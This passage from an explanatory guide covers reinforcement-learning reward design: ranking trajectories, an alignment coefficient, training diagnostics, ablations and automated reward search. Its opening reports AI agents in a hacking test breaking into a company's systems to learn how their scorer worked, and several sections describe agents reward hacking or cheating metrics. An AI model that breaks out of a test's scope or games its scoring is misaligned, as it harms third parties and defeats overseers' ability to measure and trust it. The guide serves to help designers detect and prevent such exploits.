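The same caution applies to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into its systems. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. An agent trained to maximise scores might well learn to investigate whatever produces them. But METR's conclusion is about the agents' aims during the attack and does not explain where those aims came from. Finding out would require training comparable agents with and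 without the suspect rewards, which only OpenAI could do with its own models.

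## Testing a reward function

Training comparable agents with and without a suspect reward takes the most compute of any test of a reward function, so several lighter tests should come first. The lightest is to score example trajectories with the reward function, which requires no agent, but few designers do it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners about their latest reward function. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, 18 had judged it by watching a trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories.

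### Ranking trajectories before training

A trajectory records every state and action in one attempt. The designer writes out a few trajectories, ranks them by preference, and calculates the reward each would receive. The set should include a good run, a slow complete run, a fast incomplete run, a run where the agent does nothing, and one that uses a known cheat.

In this invented example, a warehouse robot has 200 seconds to pack ten different items into a box and deliver it. It earns 3 points whenever the scanner registers an item going in and 20 for delivering the box, and it loses 0.5 points per second. The trajectories are in the designer's order of preference:

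| Trajectory | First reward | Smaller time penalty | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs ten items, delivers after 80 seconds | 10 | 42 | 42 |
| Packs ten items, delivers after 140 seconds | −20 | 36 | 36 |
| Packs six items, delivers after 30 seconds | 23 | 35 | 3 |
| Does nothing for 200 seconds | −100 | −20 | −20 |
| Scans one item ten times, delivers after 60 seconds | 20 | 44 | −30 |

The first reward ranks the fast incomplete run highest because leaving out four items loses 12 points, while finishing 50 seconds sooner saves 25. Cutting the time penalty to 0.1 points per second fixes this, but then the cheating run ranks first. The ranking matches the designer's when the reward also counts each item only once, gives points for delivery only if the box is full, and subtracts 3 points for each item missing from a delivered box.

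Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the designer and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the designer. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Five trajectories make ten pairs. The first reward ranks five correctly and five in the opposite order, so it scores 0. The smaller time penalty scores 0.2, and the full repair scores 1.

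The coefficient weights every pair equally, but a learning algorithm favors the trajectory with the highest reward. Suppose a reward function ranks 12 trajectories correctly, except that it puts the worst one, a cheat, first. It orders 55 of the 66 pairs correctly and scores 0.67, but an agent trained on it would learn to cheat. The designer should therefore check which trajectory ranks first before reading the coefficient.

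*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) explains that the coefficient scores a reward function and its discount factor as a pair, so the calculation has to include discounting. Suppose the slow robot packs an item every 13 seconds and the fast one every 4, with one step per second. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the repaired reward gives the slow complete run 13.2 points and the fast incomplete run 4.3. With γ at 0.97, it gives them 3.2 and 5.4, so the incomplete run ranks higher again, as it did under the original reward.

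Outcomes that depend on chance also belong in the table. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. That order is sensible, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten and drives safely on the rest averages 4 points, more than staying parked. The same comparison exposed bad exchange rates in published driving rewards.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two reward functions for a small game. They chose correctly 65 percent of the time from the reward functions alone and 93 percent when they also had the coefficient. The study's ranking came from the task metric, so it contained no human mistakes, and the time practitioners saved doesn't include the work of making a ranking. In the same game, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from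 1,200, so the ranked list can be short if it includes varied behaviours.

Hand-written trajectories cover only the cheats the designer has thought of. Muslimani and colleagues suggest also taking trajectories from agents partly trained on different reward functions. Any exploit that turns up later should also go into the table, so the designer can check that the next version of the reward ranks it correctly.

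### What to watch during training

Training reward can rise for the wrong reason, so the designer should log every component separately, along with a task metric the agent isn't trained on. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a language model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward was the sum of a score for the answer and a score for grounding (whether the retrieved text supported the answer), minus penalties for tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

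By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88 percent, with only about one search per question. But exact matches on questions held back from training had fallen from 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. At step 1,302, training collapsed as responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

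Verma blames the weighted sum, which rewarded good habits even when the answer was wrong, and replaced it with a gate that rewards those habits only when the answer is correct. In a later run without the gate, the agent got worse but did not collapse. The lack of a gate therefore explains the falling accuracy better than it explains the collapse.

| Sign of trouble | Possible causes | What to check |
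|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while the task metric falls | Reward hacking, or learning that doesn't carry over to new tasks | Which component is rising |
| One component supplies nearly all the reward | Too large a weight, or a reward the agent can collect repeatedly | How often the agent earns it per episode |
| Episodes become very short | Quitting, or a shortcut | How each episode ended |
| Episodes keep hitting the time limit | Farming, or getting stuck | Whether the agent is still earning reward at the end |

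These signs don't always indicate a problem. Episodes also get shorter when an agent becomes faster, and a component that supplies little of the total reward can still be essential, as the map reward in *Pokémon Red* was. With GRPO, the log should also include how much each component varies within a group, since only those differences affect the update.

Reading rollouts reveals behavior that summary metrics miss. Two of Verma's search agents could have the same accuracy even though one relied on its search results and the other ignored them and answered from memory. A few rollouts are not enough, because if an agent cheats in 5 percent of its attempts, a designer who reads ten at random has a 60 percent chance of seeing no cheating. Reading 60 reduces that chance to about 5 percent. The highest-scoring rollouts are worth reading separately, since exploits tend to be more common among them.

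Reviewing an agent's behavior can show a designer how to fix the reward. In one run of Lee and colleagues' automated system, the humanoid reached a 100 percent success rate by leaning its torso on the package, although the task called for using its hands. The system's vision-language model detected the weak hand contact, and the system changed the reward so that pushing the package forward earned points only while both hands touched it. The score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the run.

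### Changing one part at a time

Once an agent performs well, the designer should find out which parts of the reward it needs. If the reward has four terms, removing, halving and doubling each one in turn gives 12 variants. Training the original and every variant with five random seeds each takes 65 runs. If that is too many, the designer can start by only removing each term in turn, which takes 25 runs, including those for the original.

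Unfinished ablations should be labeled so that readers know how little to conclude from them. Verma reports that an agent trained on answer scores alone collapsed within about 600 steps and called its tool excessively. The tests of single components are less complete, and Verma lists them as partial or pending. The run without the grounding reward ran out of memory at about step 618, the one without the tool-call penalty stopped at about step 250, and the one without the penalty for repeated queries had not started.

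Removing terms shows only how a reward function works with the algorithm and settings used in the test. Booth and colleagues investigated how well such results carry over to other algorithms and settings.

### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

The experiments used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

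Booth and colleagues trained agents ten times on each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores on the task metric. They then changed one setting, trained again and compared the two rankings, using the statistic on which the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is based. To compare algorithms, they used 107 reward functions that people had written.

| What changed | Correlation between rankings |
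|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the rankings agree on 53.5 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Knowing which of two reward functions works better with one discount factor therefore barely helps to predict which works better with another.

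Part of this has other explanations. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so a reward that stops working may have specified a different task from the start. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, doesn't change the best policy, but the correlation was still only 0.11. Averages over ten runs also vary by chance, which lowers every correlation.

Repeat runs confirmed that the largest differences were real, though sometimes smaller than they first looked. Agents trained with one reward function averaged 232,055 steps without hunger, out of a million, with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. Over 30 new runs, Booth and colleagues estimated the DDQN average at between 94,790 and 182,944 steps and the A2C average at below 59,114. Picking the most extreme of many results had exaggerated the original gap.

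Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted when it beats an alternative under the conditions where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of conditions. They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the algorithm. They also warn that when an experiment compares algorithms on a single reward function, the winner may be the algorithm that the reward was tuned for.

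### How experts get rewards wrong

In a second study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to produce the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, but 97 percent of participants added shaping.

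Because the world was so small, Booth and colleagues could then calculate the best policy for each submitted reward function. They checked whether that policy scored as well on the task metric as the best possible policy. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the reward functions passed, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. No learning algorithm could have corrected the other 53 percent, because they specified the wrong task.

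The main cause was scoring each situation by how good it is, which 83 percent of participants did. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the ranking seems sensible. A hungry agent there earns 0.3 points on nearly every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39 percent chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and it loses a point for every step it spends both hungry and thirsty on the way back. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. Scoring whole trajectories would have exposed the mistake, because the designer would have had to total the points for an agent that never leaves the water.

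Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Of the 22 who tried more than one and submitted a function that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted it by the study's measure. One participant rejected a function that averaged 138,092 steps without hunger under DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

The 68 percent figure is weaker evidence than the 53 percent. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if any function the participant had rejected outperformed it by 20,000 steps with any of three standard algorithms. That threshold is only 4 steps per 200-step episode, and the test replaced the participant's own algorithm and settings. The result shows that most final choices were not the best for every algorithm, but participants were asked to make only one agent work. Both studies also used a single game.

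### Letting a language model write the reward

A program can carry out the trial and error instead. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto described the aim as finding the reward function R that maximises

E[F(A(R))]

where A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R, and F is the task metric. Early searches tried every option or altered small programs at random. Eureka (2023) began the current approach, in which a language model writes the candidates as code:

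1. The model receives a description of the task and the environment's code, and writes several reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each one.
3. The task metric scores the policies, and the system keeps the reward that produced the best one.
4. The model receives that score and a record of how each reward component changed during training, and writes a new set.

In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a robot arm had to press a button. Of eight reward functions from the first round, the best led to success in 89 percent of attempts and the worst in none.

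Later systems write, select or screen candidate rewards differently. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) also trains the model that proposes rewards, using the performance of the resulting policies. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues combined a vision-language model's preferences with human feedback and reported racing agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level program. *EvoNav* (2026) screens candidates with checks that need little compute before running full training. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), a language-model agent also plans the search, and it outperformed five systems that use a fixed procedure. CARD (2025) automates the trajectory-ranking test by rejecting rewards that don't rank earlier successful trajectories above earlier failed ones.

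*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six methods under equal training budgets and tested 30 design choices. Only four choices clearly helped, including keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked. Later rounds of reward design improved results less and less, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights in a sum of reward terms.

All these systems select rewards using a task metric, so the difficulty moves from designing the reward function to designing the metric. A search that trains dozens of policies and keeps the highest scorer is much more likely to find a flaw in the metric than a designer who writes one reward by hand, and it will then select the reward that exploits that flaw.

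*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports cases where policies scored well on the metric but behaved badly. On a set of humanoid tasks, the metric was the benchmark's own reward function. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of that reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned similar scores by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place, so the fault lay in the metric, not the training. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The raters were two of the researchers, but recognising such faults doesn't depend on fine judgement.

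Replacing the metric with a model that scores videos doesn't remove the problem. Force isn't visible in video, and in this study some camera angles hid the outcome from the scoring model. Lee and colleagues' system, which uses such a judge, scored 0.70 for following instructions on four humanoid tasks, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but succeeded less often (42 against 52 percent). The model that graded instruction-following could also miss the same things as the judge.

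Selection also inflates the winner's score. If 40 rewards all produce policies that succeed half the time, and each policy is tested on 20 episodes, the highest-scoring policy will appear to succeed about 74 percent of the time. The designer should therefore test the winner again on new episodes. When to stop searching is still an open question, according to *R²E* (2026).

### Accepting, revising or abandoning a reward

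A reward function is ready to use if it ranks the test trajectories correctly at the algorithm's discount factor and the agent reaches the required task metric in situations not used for tuning. Every seed should reach that level, because an average can hide a failed run. Halving or doubling a weight shouldn't make performance collapse, and a large random sample of rollouts should contain no cheating. If other people will use the reward function with different algorithms, it has to pass these tests with those algorithms too.

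Revising the reward makes sense when the designer can trace the failure to a particular term or to a glitch in the environment. Each revision should change one thing and be checked against the trajectory table again, because fixing one fault can expose another, as the smaller time penalty did for the warehouse robot. If the reward ranks the trajectories correctly but the agent doesn't learn, the problem may be exploration, the algorithm or missing information in the agent's input, and changing the reward could make a correct description of the task wrong.

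A designer should abandon a reward when each repair leads to a new exploit, or when the reward works only within a narrow range of weights that changes with the random seed. A constraint or a gate may then express the requirement better. If the agent sometimes succeeds without help, the task metric itself is worth trying as the reward. In Booth and colleagues' comparison of 107 reward functions, the task metric was the best for both PPO and A2C.

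If the agent scores well on the task metric but people watching it object to its behavior, the metric is wrong, and the designer should correct it before changing the reward.
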